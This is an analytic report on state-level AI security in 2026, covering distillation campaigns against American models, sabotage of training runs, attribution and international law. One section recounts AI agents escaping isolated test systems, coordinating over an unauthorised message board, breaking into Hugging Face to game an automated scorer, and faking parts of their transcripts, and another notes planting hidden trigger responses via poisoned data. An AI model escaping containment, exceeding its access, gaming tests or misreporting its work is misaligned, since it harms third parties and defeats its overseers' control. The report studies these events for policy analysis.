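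MiniMax's campaign accounted for more than 13 million exchanges, Moonshot's for more than 3.4 million and that of DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, for just over 150,000, or less than one percent of the total. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic attributed the campaigns "with high confidence" using internet addresses, details of the requests and clues from the infrastructure behind them. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. Anthropic traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

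This is much stronger evidence than the victim of a weight theft is likely to have, although outsiders can't verify most of it. Anthropic also has a stake in the government's response, because it sells the product being copied and supports the chip controls that distillation helps to evade.

In response, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 22 April. The next day, in a memorandum called NSTM-4, the White House science office accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns, but named no companies. The office promised to share intelligence with American developers, help them improve their defences, and "explore" ways of holding the culprits accountable. It also conceded, in a passage quoted by Asia Times, that models made by distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original." The State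 Department then told American diplomats to raise the issue abroad.

According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the Act would give the government 180 days to identify who had carried out extraction attacks and who had supplied the fraudulent accounts. The government would also publish a list of attackers, and officials would then vote on adding them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to whom controlled American exports need a licence. The president could also freeze the attackers' property, but wouldn't have to. The article defends that discretion, arguing that a president can offer not to impose a penalty in exchange for better behaviour.

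In mid-June, Reuters reported that the administration had been about to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List, but had held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. The headline of Collins (2026), *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*, gives military and intelligence support, not distillation, as the ground for listing DeepSeek. Still, Chinese developers could see that the wider trade relationship had protected one of them from a penalty.

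Later that month Anthropic told lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April, the day the House committee advanced its bill, and 5 June.

### July: Fable and Kimi K3

On 17 July, Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters that the company said came close to Fable, then one of Anthropic's most advanced models. Five days later, Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. He also accused the company of using advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, probably for training. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that when covert, industrial-scale distillation crosses into intellectual-property theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table."

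China immediately rejected the accusation. AsiaOne quotes a spokesman for its Washington embassy calling Kratsios's comments "entirely unfounded," and PC Gamer reported that the embassy had called the White House's claims in April "pure slander." According to ICTbusiness' *China Responds to US AI Sanctions Threat*, the Chinese Commerce Ministry said that the allegations had no factual or legal basis and that China would act to protect its interests if the United States materially harmed them. The ministry called distillation a common technique, claimed that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and said that nearly 200 American start-ups had urged Washington not to restrict Chinese open-source models.

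The ministry also complained that Washington was ignoring how close together Chinese and American models were released. This is a fair point about K3, which Moonshot unveiled only 38 days after the 9 June date on Anthropic's system card for Fable. Fable was also off the market for part of that time because of American export controls, which were lifted at the end of June. Pretraining a model of K3's size takes weeks or months, so Fable can hardly have supplied K3's basic abilities. Moonshot credits K3's improvements over earlier models to changes in architecture and denies that they came from distillation.

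The short interval doesn't rule out distillation during post-training, however. MiniMax had redirected its traffic to a new model within a day, and the Shanghai researchers had used only a few thousand answers. Two weeks at the highest rate Anthropic later reported for Alibaba would yield around 40 million exchanges. It is quite possible that Moonshot used Fable to refine K3 and that K3 would have been strong without it. British and American government testers found K3's hacking abilities well below those of other frontier models, so any copying did not reproduce all of Fable's abilities.

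The two governments sounded less divided in private. At talks in Chengdu that month, according to The Straits Times, American officials warned that some collection of model outputs could amount to intellectual-property theft. Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice and said they were open to acting where it did amount to theft, but made no concrete commitments. Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection.

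### September: the advisory and the 151 million exchanges

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies claimed that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes the allegation that Moonshot distilled 18 American models, including Fable, for its K2 and K3 models. The July timing therefore matters less, because most of the alleged copying didn't depend on Fable.

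The agencies were more careful about the Chinese state. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness," which is a much weaker claim than that Beijing ordered them. The difference matters a great deal for a red line between states, because a government that only knows what a company is doing is less clearly responsible for it. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* also warns that if developers follow the advice to quietly alter their answers to suspected distillers, an ordinary customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it.

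Two days later, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to the Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). That is over nine times the total for all three companies in February. The traffic peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. The May to July period overlaps with the one in Anthropic's June letter, so the two Alibaba figures shouldn't be added together.

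Anthropic said it had disrupted seven Chinese developers in eight months. It alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude and used the replies as training data. Such traffic is harder to spot than large numbers of repetitive prompts, because real customers ask varied questions. The practice would also have exposed those customers' sensitive information to a company they didn't know they were dealing with.

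China again denied wrongdoing and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used the allegations to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The same article gives some support to China's charge of double standards, since the American company Thinking Machines reportedly used outputs from other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its own.

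### What penalties has anyone paid?

As of early December 2026, the United States does not appear to have sanctioned any Chinese company for distillation or put one on the Entity List for it. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found no such listing as of mid-October. A month later, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the April bill and the administration to use the list. Congress also hasn't settled what it wants to forbid. A separate bill from October, described in MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*, would have the government's standards agency define a distillation attack.

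The Commerce Department added Z.AI to the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, yet the September advisory accuses it of extracting billions of tokens from American models by mid-2026. Being on the list evidently doesn't stop a company from distilling, so threatening to list Z.AI again would accomplish nothing.

A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November hurts several of the accused companies. It requires licences for certain overseas data centres that supply Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced computing power. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters that losing all such access could stretch the gap between its major releases from six months to a year or more. But the rule applies to companies because they are headquartered in China or another restricted country. Moonshot would face it even if it stopped prompting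 Claude, so the rule can't be used to reward it for stopping.

American developers have acted more directly against distillation by banning accounts, tightening identity checks and changing their products. In October, for example, Anthropic stopped users from editing the conversation history in ways that helped them extract its models' reasoning. If the account of Z.AI's delay is right, these measures have done more to discourage distillation than any threat from the US government.

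### Would a line at distillation weaken the line at weight theft?

Distillation may be too common to forbid. American developers routinely distil their own models, and the Reuters review found Chinese universities and a food-delivery company training on American outputs. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market that sells Chinese customers, including professors, students and hobbyists, access to Claude at 70 to 90 percent below the official price. Resellers provide foreign phone numbers and forged identity documents, and some recruit people in poor countries to pass identity checks in person. Resellers also sell logs of their customers' conversations to model developers. Closing one company's fake accounts would leave most of this market in place.

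On this view, if Washington announced a red line at distillation, people would cross it every day. A government considering stealing weights would see Washington call distillation theft, threaten sanctions and then do nothing, and might reasonably doubt the next threat.

Supporters of sanctions can reply that nobody proposes to punish students or hobbyists. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* explains that the administration accepts small-scale or authorised distillation and objects to industrial-scale campaigns that use fraudulent accounts, evade controls or violate developers' terms. Anthropic has named seven developers, few enough to investigate. The victim's logs can provide evidence, and a company can easily avoid opening thousands of accounts under false names. Doing nothing also encourages distillers, who, as Just Security points out, currently gain a great deal and face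 almost no consequences.

The reply works better with a narrow definition. The April bill has drawn criticism for relying on breaches of terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, relays a proposal that the definition require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. That would exclude most ordinary use, but it would also exclude a developer that buys conversation logs from a reseller, since the developer has committed no account fraud itself. Broadening the definition to cover purchased logs would bring back the problem of policing an entire market.

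Even a well-defined line needs a penalty that Washington is willing to impose. Just Security proposes starting with the Entity List and moving to full financial sanctions only if the companies persist, with stated conditions for relief at every step. It acknowledges that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, for which the United States has few substitutes. Sanctions would also hurt American businesses that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. These consequences might be acceptable after the theft of a frontier model's weights, but they are harder to justify for a campaign when nobody outside the company can measure its effect on the finished product.

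Leaving a distillation campaign unpunished needn't ruin a threat against weight theft. Weight theft is rarer and gives the thief far more, so other governments could reasonably expect a harsher response to it. But this depends on Washington distinguishing the two acts, and in 2026 it mostly didn't. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act uses "theft" for copying outputs, and Bessent threatened to answer distillation with the same sanctions that a government might want to reserve for stolen weights. It would be safer to treat distillation as a commercial offence, answered with better safeguards and limited trade penalties, and to keep the word "theft" and the heavier threats for taking weights.

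## How could AI infrastructure be sabotaged, and could the victim tell who did it?

Sabotage can stop a developer from training its next model for anywhere from an hour to several years, depending largely on what the developer has saved and how much spare capacity it has. If its weights, methods or outputs leak instead, the developer still has a working model and can keep training the next one. The recovery times below are rough and assume that the developer keeps copies of its weights at more than one site.

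| Effect | What the victim loses | Recovery | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent degradation | All training since the last clean copy, plus the time spent searching for the fault | Weeks or months | Equipment, methods, earlier copies |
| Interruption | Training since the last saved copy | Hours or days | Nearly everything |
| Destroyed equipment | Chips and buildings | Weeks with spare capacity elsewhere, otherwise a year or more | Copies stored elsewhere, methods, staff |
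| Loss of power or cooling | The use of the site | Hours, or a year or more for heavy electrical equipment | Chips and weights |
| Loss of chip supply | Future chips | Years | Everything already installed |

### Corrupting a run without stopping it

During a training run, the developer regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. When something goes wrong, it returns to the last good one, so

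time lost = time since the last good copy + time to find and fix the cause.

Suppose a developer saves a copy of its model every two hours during a ten-week training run. If the run crashes in week seven, the developer loses at most two hours of training, plus the time it takes to restart. If someone instead began corrupting the run in week three and the engineers only notice in week seven, every copy saved since week three is bad. The developer then loses four weeks of training, plus the time spent looking for the cause, and it must have kept a copy from before the corruption began to resume from there.

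No state is publicly known to have sabotaged the infrastructure behind a frontier model, so the best evidence comes from accidents. Chips sometimes produce wrong results without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) attributes this to hidden defects that show up only under certain conditions or after heavy use. In 2023, Google's Gemini team estimated that such events could affect training every one to two weeks, according to *TrainSDC* (2026).

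Many of these events are harmless. *TrainSDC* introduced faults into training and measured both the biggest jump in the model's error and how much of that increase remained at the end. The faults that caused the biggest jumps were often not the ones that did lasting damage. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) found that the error often looked normal while faulty hardware was corrupting the model. A saboteur could aim for that kind of damage. Protection against accidental faults would help. The protection tested in *TrainSDC* kept some badly affected runs from collapsing, but it was designed for random faults, and a saboteur could study it first.

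An attacker could also sabotage a model by poisoning its training data. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* cites research showing that an attacker needs nearly the same number of poisoned samples however large the training set is, so poisoning even a large one takes little effort. But the research mainly concerned planting a hidden response to a trigger phrase, which is easier than making a model worse at everything.

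Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* suggests that China could plant a hidden response in an American model, or merely claim to have done so, and leave the United States unable to trust the model with sensitive work. Covert methods may carry less legal risk. *Attacking Big Data*, published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, argues that some cyber sabotage of Chinese AI would fall short of a use of force.

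### Interruptions

An attack that only stops a run does much less harm, and the developer may not have to wait for repairs. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* points out that training depends far less on location than many other uses of a data centre do. The developer can therefore move the run to another site if it can find one with enough chips. Few companies leave a large cluster idle, so the move would probably displace other work.

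OpenAI's technical report on the events of July 2026 describes a small interruption. On 4 July, heavy activity by the company's own AI agents brought down a server that supplied software to its research systems. OpenAI took the server offline the next day, made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

Saved copies help only if the attacker can't reach them. In July 2026, a hacker wiped Romania's land registry, including its backups, after failing to extort money from the agency that runs it. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that the official websites had been down for a week and that notaries couldn't record sales.

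A rival would have to attack a project repeatedly to delay it for years, and each attack would reveal a weakness that the victim could fix. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's project at all.

### Destroying chips and cutting off new ones

A state that destroys a rival's data centre, as Iran tried to do in the Gulf in 2026, mainly gains time, since copies of the weights may survive elsewhere. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, models how long such attacks would delay a rival. It removes a share of one country's chips and calculates how much later that country could train a given system.

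Destroying 50 to 90 percent of a country's existing chips had very little effect, because the country kept adding new ones. Suppose its stock would normally double every year, and an attack destroys 90 percent. Over the next twelve months, the factories would deliver as many chips as the country had before the attack. The country would regain its old total in about eleven months, and after two years it would be only four or five months behind schedule.

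Attacks on the factories caused nearly ten times as much delay at their peak, since they cut off replacements. They worked best early on, before the victim had installed most of the chips it needed. Overall, the author estimates a delay of roughly one to five years, and no more than three if the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities). The victim could recover by pooling its surviving chips. In the model, giving nine-tenths of them to the leading developer nearly cancelled out the effect of a combined attack on data centres and factories.

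The estimate depends on forecasts of chip production and of how quickly AI will speed up its own development. It also assumes that the victim keeps racing, but a government that had just lost several dozen sites to a nuclear-armed rival might stop. Still, the basic point about replacement seems sound, and *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also questions whether sabotage can keep a rival from making progress.

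The chip supply is harder to replace than any one data centre. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that AI chips are largely fabricated and packaged in Taiwan, and that the United States would need years to bring supply chains home. It also warns that parts from existing suppliers could have something harmful built in. The developer would then have to look for silent corruption again, possibly in thousands of machines at once.

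An attack on power or cooling usually only interrupts a training run. Chips normally shut themselves down when they overheat, and the run can resume once the site is working again. Large power transformers are an exception because manufacturers build them to order, so a replacement can take a year or more. Until it arrives, the data centre may have no power even if its chips are undamaged.

A rival could also try to stop the site from opening. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) suggests that information campaigns could stir up existing anger about data centres and the electricity and water projects they need. Some American counties already have moratoriums on new data centres, according to Brookings, so a foreign campaign would be hard to distinguish from sincere local opposition.

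### Stuxnet

Stuxnet is the best-documented case of covert sabotage against a rival's strategic technology. The software attacked Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, where thousands of centrifuges spin to separate uranium isotopes. One version interfered with valves and replayed recordings of normal readings so that the operators would see nothing wrong. A later version changed the speed of the rotors. Journalists and researchers generally attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither government has formally admitted responsibility.

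Stuxnet stayed hidden for more than two and a half years. A Belarusian company discovered it in June 2010, and the security company Symantec later found a version that somebody had submitted to a public virus-checking service in November 2007.

The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that the attack put about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges out of action in late 2009 or early 2010. The search for a cause did further harm. David Sanger of the *New York Times* reported in 2012 that when a few machines failed, the Iranians would shut down whole groups of 164 to look for sabotage, and that they dismissed some staff.

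Analysts disagree about how much time Iran lost. Sanger reported that Obama administration officials put the delay at 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka argued in the *RUSI Journal* in 2013 that the evidence for a serious effect was weak, because Iran's enrichment capacity grew during the period. She added that the attack may even have helped Iran on balance. Her evidence doesn't rule out a delay, since capacity might have grown faster without the attack, but it does suggest that the attack fell well short of stopping Iran.

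Iran is thought to have replied by attacking a different industry. According to a US indictment, hackers working for Iranian companies flooded American banks' websites with traffic between late 2011 and 2013. A 2013 memo from the US National Security Agency, later published by *The Intercept*, described these attacks as retaliation for Western action against Iran's nuclear sector. Some analysts also see the 2012 attack that wiped tens of thousands of computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco as part of Iran's reply, but the memo linked it to an earlier attack on Iran's oil industry. A state that sabotages a rival's AI project therefore can't assume that the rival will retaliate only against AI.

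A training run is easier to restore than a centrifuge plant because the developer can copy saved weights back onto the machines, whereas Iran had to replace broken centrifuges. But the developer has to find the cause first, or the same failure will happen again.

### A bug, an insider, a criminal or a state?

A developer whose training run is ruined must establish that someone sabotaged it before trying to identify the attacker. Suppose, for illustration, that accidents ruin 10% of runs and hostile states ruin 0.5%. A ruined run is then twenty times as likely to result from an accident as from state sabotage. To consider the two equally likely, investigators would need evidence that is twenty times as likely to appear after sabotage as after an accident. Traces of an outsider changing the training code might be strong enough, but an odd bug wouldn't be.

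If sabotage silently corrupted a training run, the victim could spend months looking for the cause. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) notes that even accidental corruption can go unnoticed for long periods and take a lot of work to track down.

If the failure was sabotage, an employee with legitimate access could have done it without leaving anything unusual in the logs. Criminals often ask for money, as the hacker in Romania did, but a state can pretend to be a criminal or hire one. Delaney's list of possible attacks includes covertly paying American criminals to cut cables or damage grid connections. The police might arrest those criminals without learning which government paid them.

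A government may also know who did it but be unwilling to explain how it knows. In 2014 hackers attacked Sony Pictures, and the FBI blamed North Korea in under four weeks. Some outside experts found the published evidence unconvincing. The *New York Times* later reported that the National Security Agency had already been inside North Korean networks, which would explain why the government was confident but reluctant to show its evidence. An ally deciding whether to join sanctions might have to accept such an accusation without seeing the evidence behind it.

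### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, with certain safeguards switched off. The models were running as agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps without a person directing each one, on systems meant to be isolated from the internet. The models got out of these systems and broke into Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets.

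The intrusion into Hugging Face's main systems lasted from 11 to 13 July. The company reported the attack to law enforcement, then made it public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) blamed an autonomous AI system but said the company didn't know which model the system used. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

OpenAI began investigating on 19 July after an alert about unusual activity on its own network. The next day it found Hugging Face login credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and had also found the outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, that its models were responsible.

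OpenAI invited outside researchers to study what the agents had done, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to communicate and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI had first said that the models were looking for secret information to cheat with on the test, according to ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'*. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway.

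METR could read the agents' own reasoning, which gave it better evidence of the attacker's motive than investigators usually have. But OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR's team had six days on site and relied heavily on AI tools that it called "often-unreliable." About 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated contained passages that the agents had faked, although all the fakery it saw was small in scale. A government investigating a foreign attack would probably have no transcripts to read.

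Damage doesn't seem to have been the agents' goal. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models, and Adrien Carreira, one of its employees, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things." But the agents had gained enough control to alter some of the company's systems. If their task had given them a reason to corrupt a dataset or stop a rival's training run, they might well have done so.

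No government ordered the intrusion, and OpenAI didn't intend it. Hannes Cools, a social scientist quoted in The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026), objects to saying the agents acted on their own, because people at OpenAI chose to switch off safeguards. This is a good argument for holding the company responsible, but it doesn't make the attack an act of the American state.

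Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, didn't publicly suspect a state either. Before OpenAI came forward, he said the attack seemed to come from a frontier lab, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Its AI Models Were Behind Autonomous Cyberattack On Hugging Face* (2026). He was right, but his company and OpenAI are both American. If a Chinese developer had found an American lab's server name in its logs just after a training run failed, it might easily have suspected the US government.

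OpenAI couldn't have cleared up such a suspicion right away, because it didn't know its agents were involved until a week after the intrusion ended. If someone had asked before then, it could have sincerely but wrongly denied responsibility. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in late June, OpenAI's staff had already traced suspicious network activity to the hacking test and decided they didn't need to stop it.

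Governments have suspected the wrong culprit before. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible strikes on Iraq, someone broke into American military computers. Officials suspected Iraq, but the hackers turned out to be two Californian teenagers and a young Israeli.

Future victims may not have a company like OpenAI to supply missing evidence. Uren expects open-weight models to be capable of similar hacking soon, and their developers would have no logs to check.

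### Do states attribute well enough when it matters?

Some scholars think people exaggerate the difficulty of attributing the most serious attacks. Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan argued in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015) that the quality of attribution depends on the time, skill and money a government devotes to it, which depend on the stakes. Jon Lindsay argued the same year that attacks on valuable, well-defended targets need more preparation and so leave more evidence for investigators. The list of suspects for sabotage of a frontier training run would also be short, because few states have both the ability and a motive.

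Past cases support this view fairly well. Stuxnet's authorship was an open secret within two years of its discovery. In 1998, investigators identified the teenagers within weeks, before the mistaken suspicion of Iraq had led to any retaliation. A government can also act on less evidence than a criminal court would need.

But the argument applies only to victims who know they are under attack, and Iran did not know for years. AI agents also make a sophisticated attack weaker evidence of a state's involvement. OpenAI's agents went from running code on a single Hugging Face machine to having administrative control across several clusters in under 13 hours. An investigator who saw that in 2020 would have had good reason to suspect an intelligence agency.

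Attribution also has to arrive in time to be useful. A government planning sanctions can wait six months for better evidence and lose little, but one whose training run has just failed, and which believes a rival is weeks from a decisive lead, may feel unable to wait even the nine days between the start of the Hugging Face intrusion and its identification.

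## What does international law allow a victim state to do?

Once a state has identified its attacker, its lawful responses depend on how international law classifies the act. From least to most serious, the categories are roughly unfriendly but lawful acts, breaches of sovereignty, prohibited intervention, uses of force and armed attacks. More serious acts permit harsher responses, but only an armed attack clearly entitles the victim to use force in self-defence.

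No treaty deals specifically with attacks on AI projects, so lawyers work from the UN Charter and customary law, which is what states generally do because they believe the law requires it. The leading judgment on force and intervention is *Nicaragua v. United States*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1986 after the United States had armed rebels in Nicaragua and mined its ports. For hacking, the usual reference is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), in which a group of legal experts set out how they thought existing law applied. The CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, hosted the project, but the manual is not legally binding. Many governments have since published their own positions, which carry more weight because states make customary law.

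These rules concern the acts of states. In CCDCOE's *National position of Austria (2024)*, Austria's government says a company's hacking counts as a state's act if the company follows the state's instructions or works under its direction or effective control. American agencies wrote in September 2026 that China's government was probably aware of distillation campaigns, but under this test awareness is not enough to make the campaigns China's own acts. Austria adds that a government that knows of such activity on its territory must take reasonable steps to stop it, but only if the activity violates another state's rights. Breaking a company's terms of service probably does not violate a state's rights.

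### Replies that need no justification

A state may always respond to an unfriendly act with a lawful unfriendly act of its own. Lawyers call this retorsion, and it includes expelling diplomats, ending aid and imposing most trade sanctions. Between 1981 and 1985, the United States stopped economic aid to Nicaragua, cut its sugar quota by 90 percent and imposed a trade embargo. The International Court of Justice did not regard these measures as unlawful intervention, but it found that the embargo broke a 1956 treaty between the two countries. A government should therefore check its treaties before imposing sanctions.

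A state can use retorsion even if the other side hasn't broken the law. Arden, the imaginary victim in the earlier example, could restrict trade with Belmark even if it were only moderately confident that Belmark was responsible and hadn't settled whether the intrusion was illegal. This makes sanctions a convenient penalty for weight theft.

Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, considers sanctions inadequate, partly because they impose costs after the fact without protecting the weights. Nearly every other response to a theft has the same weakness. The more serious objection is that each ally imposes sanctions under its own domestic law. Even if many allies do so together, they haven't jointly found that the theft broke international law, and Kurosaki thinks they would need such a finding for any stronger collective response.

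### Is it illegal for a state to steal weights?

No general rule of international law forbids peacetime espionage, perhaps because many states spy on others even though nearly all make it a crime to spy on them. According to CCDCOE's *Peacetime cyber espionage*, the Tallinn experts concluded that cyber espionage is not unlawful in itself, although the method might be. The same is true of stealing commercial secrets. The CCDCOE says states haven't agreed that the World Trade Organization's rules on intellectual property protect trade secrets against foreign governments. On the traditional view, then, an intelligence officer who copies a model's weights commits a crime under the victim state's law, but the officer's government hasn't necessarily broken international law.

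Copying the weights normally requires entering computers on another state's territory, and states disagree about whether that entry alone violates sovereignty and is therefore unlawful. France regards "any unauthorised penetration" of its systems by another state as a breach of sovereignty, and the CCDCOE reports a similar position from Iran. The African Union's *Common African Position on the Application of International Law* (2024) likewise treats all unauthorised access by a foreign state as unlawful, however little harm it causes.

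The Tallinn experts and most Western governments require more: physical damage, loss of function, or interference with something only a government does, such as running elections. Copying a file usually involves none of these. Denmark accepts that sovereignty is a binding rule but adds that some hostile cyber acts fall outside international law.

Austria holds that industrial espionage against companies "may" violate sovereignty, and gives the example of a foreign ministry that has to shut down its whole computer system to remove a spy. By analogy, a developer that had to take a cluster offline for a week after a theft would have a better case than one whose weights were only copied. A commentary in Just Security notes that Austria doesn't make clear whether any intrusion would be too harmless to count.

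The United Kingdom denies that sovereignty is currently a separate rule in cyberspace, and it attached a reservation when NATO's other members affirmed in 2020 that such a rule exists. The United States has avoided taking a side. In a 2016 speech that the CCDCOE quotes, the State Department's legal adviser, Brian Egan, said that remote operations on another state's computers aren't automatically unlawful, especially if they have little or no effect there.

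Kurosaki warns that the British and American positions, which leave both countries' intelligence agencies free to enter foreign networks, also leave both countries with no clear legal complaint when a rival takes an American model's weights. Kurosaki expects customary law to move towards the French and African view, partly because states now treat AI as vital to their security. For example, the Biden administration imposed export controls on advanced weights, which amounted to an official finding that their spread threatened national security, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

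This evidence shows that governments value weights, but not that they consider stealing them illegal. Governments also value their codes and war plans, and have long tolerated espionage against both. Kurosaki replies that a state which loses weights loses the capability itself, rather than information about it, but the theft leaves the owner's copy intact.

If the United States declared weight theft a breach of sovereignty, other states could use the same argument against American espionage. In 2014 the *New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* reported that the US National Security Agency had broken into servers at Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. The US government would have to decide whether protecting its AI companies was worth giving China a legal claim over operations like that one.

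### Countermeasures

A state that has suffered a breach of international law may take countermeasures as well as impose sanctions. Countermeasures are non-forcible acts that would normally be illegal. For instance, the state could stop performing a treaty obligation, or break into the thief's servers and delete the stolen weights.

Austria sets out the usual conditions for countermeasures. They must aim to make the wrongdoer stop and repair the harm, not to punish it. They must also be proportionate, and the victim must first call on the other state to stop and give notice of what it intends, unless the matter is urgent. Countermeasures should be reversible as far as possible, and deletion may not be. If the victim takes countermeasures against the wrong state, it commits a breach of its own.

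The sovereignty dispute affects whether the victim may delete the stolen copy. If every intrusion breaches sovereignty, the theft was illegal and the victim may well be entitled to delete the copy. If only intrusions that cause damage do, the theft was probably legal, and the victim would become the wrongdoer by destroying files on a foreign server to undo it.

Allies have fewer options than the victim. The United States accused Nicaragua of acts against other states, and the International Court of Justice held that those acts could have justified proportionate countermeasures only by the states that had suffered them. Austria would also let other states take countermeasures when the breached obligation is owed to the whole world, as with the ban on genocide, but it expects cyber operations to breach such obligations only rarely. An ally of a state whose model weights were stolen could therefore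 impose sanctions but probably couldn't take countermeasures.

### When sabotage becomes intervention

Prohibited intervention is coercion over matters that a state is entitled to decide for itself, such as its economic system or foreign policy. The judges in *Nicaragua* called coercion the "very essence" of prohibited intervention. Stealing model weights doesn't usually qualify, because the victim can still set its own policy as freely as before.

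Sabotage may be coercive, depending on its purpose. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, writing for the Lieber Institute, consider how the United States might corrupt China's training data and conclude that a carefully designed operation could avoid breaching international law. They accept that it might be coercive if the United States meant to dictate China's actions or take away a decision that is China's to make. Whether to build advanced AI is plausibly such a decision. The African Union defines coercion more broadly than many states do, as a policy designed to restrain another state's will. Its definition includes threats and failed attempts, and doesn't require that the victim lose all freedom of choice.

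A state that wants to use sabotage to deter a rival's project has to warn the rival, but that warning is also good evidence of coercion.

Silently corrupting a training run may also breach sovereignty. Ireland holds that interfering with data or impairing infrastructure can be enough, and corruption that destroys four weeks' work does both. Kurosaki worries more about hidden responses planted through poisoned data. These may stay dormant for years, making it hard to show any loss of function until the damage is done. On the French view, the victim would need to show only that a foreign state had entered its systems without permission.

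### Can malware be a use of force?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another. "Force" here means armed force, because the drafters rejected a proposal to include other kinds of pressure. According to CCDCOE's *Use of force*, most governments apply this rule to cyber operations by asking whether an operation's "scale and effects" are comparable to those of an ordinary armed operation. The phrase comes from *Nicaragua*, where the judges used it to distinguish an armed attack from a mere border incident.

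Cyber operations that kill people or wreck property are fairly easy to classify. The Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* quotes Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, who counted operations that directly cause "death, injury, or significant destruction" as probable uses of force. His examples included opening a dam and crashing aircraft. Austria gives a smaller example, in which a state badly damages a power station through the station's computers and causes a blackout of several hours. Malware that burned out a data centre's transformers would fit Austria's example quite well.

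Suppose instead that the malware wipes every server, and the staff need three weeks to restore them. Nothing has broken, but the data centre has been as useless as if it had. Governments disagree about such cases:

| State | Can a cyber operation be force without physical damage? |
|---|---|
| France | Possibly, depending on who did it, how far they got in, what they intended and what they hit |
| Ireland | Yes, for example if it significantly impairs critical infrastructure |
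| Austria | It may be |
| Italy | Controversial, but arguable where it interrupts essential services |
| Israel | Open to further examination as practice develops |

Supporters of the wider definition can argue that a modern economy may suffer more from a long outage than from a small bomb. But Brazil pointed out in 2021 that no state was generally known to have claimed that a cyberattack broke the rule against force, and it urged caution about comparing cyberattacks with the use of force. Finland stressed that the Charter exists to prevent escalation. A broad definition of force makes it easier for governments to describe a computer failure as an act of war.

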